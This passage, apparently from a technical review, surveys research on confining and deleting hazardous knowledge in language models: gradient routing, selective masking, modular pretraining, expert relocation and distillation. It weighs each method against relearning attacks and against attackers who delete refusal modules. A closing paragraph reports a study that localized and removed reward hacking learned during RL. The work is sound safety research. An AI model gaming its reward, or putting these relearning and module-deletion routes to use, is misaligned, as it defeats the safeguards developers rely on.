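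Cloud and colleagues used this to confine knowledge from stories mentioning forests or trees to extra neurons in a 28-million-parameter model. They deleted those neurons, briefly trained the model on other stories to repair it, and then tried to restore the lost ability by training on 64 forest stories. When they labelled every forest story in the original training data, their method resisted relearning no better than RMU, after correcting for its general damage to the model. A model that had never seen the forest stories resisted relearning best.

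In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed only 20 virology-related words to the marked neurons. After they deleted those neurons, repaired the model and retrained it on two virology texts, its loss was 0.182 above the original level on hazardous biology text and 0.032 above it on ordinary web text. The difference persisted when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the marked neurons had learned more than those words.

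Ghosal and colleagues tested a similar method on repeated stories and found two problems. The unmarked neurons learned nothing from the blocked text, not even general patterns of language. The unmarked neurons also trained while the marked neurons were active and came to depend on them, so deleting the marked neurons harmed the model, and longer training increased the harm.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this dependence with selective gradient masking, which treats three kinds of training text differently:

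| Training text | Marked parameters | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Marked parameters only |
| Labelled as safe | Off | All other parameters |
| Unlabelled | On | Everything |

The method in the second row is a form of dropout in which the label determines the mask. It trains the rest of the network to work without the part that the developer will delete.

### Relearning and the cost to general ability

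Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared it with models trained on filtered text. A weak filter removed biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

They expressed each result as lost computation. A loss of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation would have done as well. On biology, the loss was 99% with selective masking and 95% to 96% with the filters. The table gives the other losses and the amount of biology text that brought each model back to an ordinary model's level.

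| Method | Loss on related subjects | Loss on general knowledge | Biology text to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |

The filters improved general knowledge because the saved computation went into training on other subjects. An ordinary model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million tokens to relearn it. Relearning therefore took about seven times as long after selective masking as after RMU.

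The masked model was slightly worse at everything, which could explain part of that durability. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model relearned biology about as slowly as the weakly filtered one, so deleting the marked parameters was roughly as effective as never training on the labelled biology articles.

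This supports the idea that confining a capability makes it easier to remove, but it doesn't show that ordinary unlearning fails because of spare copies. Deletion removes the marked knowledge whether the model holds several copies of it or a single copy that RMU would only have blocked.

### When some of the data are mislabelled

When filtering misses unwanted text, the model learns from it normally. Confinement can catch some of this text. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leak of under 1%. The leak was no more than 2% when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was larger in smaller models.

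Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The marked parameters first learn Spanish from the labelled text. When the network then trains on unlabelled Spanish, those parameters already predict much of it, so the rest of the network has less error to correct. Shilov and colleagues' measurements support this explanation, since Spanish text mainly updated the marked parameters even without masking.

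Absorption also explains why random dropout has the opposite effect. Suppose the marked parameters supply 90% of a signal that the network needs. With a squared-error loss, the rest of the network receives a tenth of the gradient it would receive without them. If dropout sometimes switched the marked parameters off, the rest of the network would receive the full gradient at those steps and learn to supply the signal itself.

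The benefit has also appeared in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small removable module to every layer for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. They trained models with 800 million parameters, labelling only half the data. With the relevant modules removed, the model predicted text on the deleted subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. With complete labels, removing the modules closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, including after fine-tuning on 512 sequences from the deleted subjects.

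### Relocating knowledge in a finished model

These methods require pretraining from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that the router most favoured for hazardous text over general text, and weakened the originals. They then trained only the copies on hazardous text, while general text bypassed them. An added loss pushed the router to send hazardous text to the copies, the reverse of load balancing for that subject. Finally, they deleted the copies and used RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

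In Qwen3.5, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and the MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Restoring the deleted experts raised the biology score to 80.8%, so they could supply nearly all of the missing knowledge.

Deleting the added experts can still leave the knowledge in the rest of the network. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. The added experts did matter, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%. But relocation seems to have created a removable copy of the knowledge without erasing much of the original.

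Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. They kept the removable experts in place during this training, so that the experts could absorb whatever the model relearned, and deleted them afterwards. Qwen3.5's biology score ended at 42.8% with their method and 78.3% with RMU alone. The method could help a developer who wants to continue training before release. An attacker would start from the released model, which no longer has those experts, so the result doesn't measure resistance to a relearning attack.

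### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation doesn't require locating a capability in the weights. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues used it to separate what a model does from what its weights still contain (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025).

They took a model that knew English and Korean and trained it until its outputs closely matched those of a model that had never seen Korean. The trained model still relearned Korean much faster than the other model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The first model must therefore have kept something in its weights that helped it relearn Korean but didn't show in its outputs, which could have been spare copies of the capability or a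 single blocked mechanism.

A new student model inherits neither, because it learns only from the teacher's outputs. When Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning on the teacher and then distilled it into a student, the student resisted relearning much better than the teacher. The results were weaker when unlearning had worked poorly, probably because the teacher's outputs still revealed some of the unwanted ability.

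Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. Larger values of α made the repaired model more resistant but required more training. At its strongest, the method matched perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation needed for full retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

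To remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to zero, which shrinks every weight by a quarter, like weight decay applied in one large step. Distillation then rebuilds only what is present in the teacher's outputs. The model relearned the hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

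### Spreading refusal and confining a capability in one model

A developer could in principle confine dangerous knowledge during pretraining, delete it, and then train refusal with the random head dropout that Huang and colleagues used. An attacker who removed refusal would then find little dangerous knowledge left in the model. Refusal would still be useful, because users can supply the missing information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is.

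The order of refusal training and deletion matters because requests for help with a biological weapon resemble the text that the developer wants to confine. If refusal training came first, the marked parameters might absorb part of the refusal mechanism, and deletion would remove that part. Random dropout could also undo the confinement if it switched off the marked parameters while the rest of the network was learning from dangerous text. Deleting the knowledge first avoids both problems, but a developer who also wants a full version for vetted users would have to keep the marked parameters through post-training.

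None of the experiments described here combines a removable capability with refusal that the developer has deliberately spread. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation their modules create. Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning test comes closest to answering this. With the removable experts deleted, biology scores were 10 points higher after instruction training than before it in Qwen3.5, and 25 points higher in Intern-S2. Post-training can therefore weaken confinement considerably, even when it isn't aimed at the confined subject.

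Training can also confine a behaviour to one part of a model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used this method to remove reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measure success. In small test environments, the hacking disappeared completely once the researchers removed the part that had learned it. If a developer confined refusal to a separate module in the same way, an attacker with the weights could delete that module just as easily.
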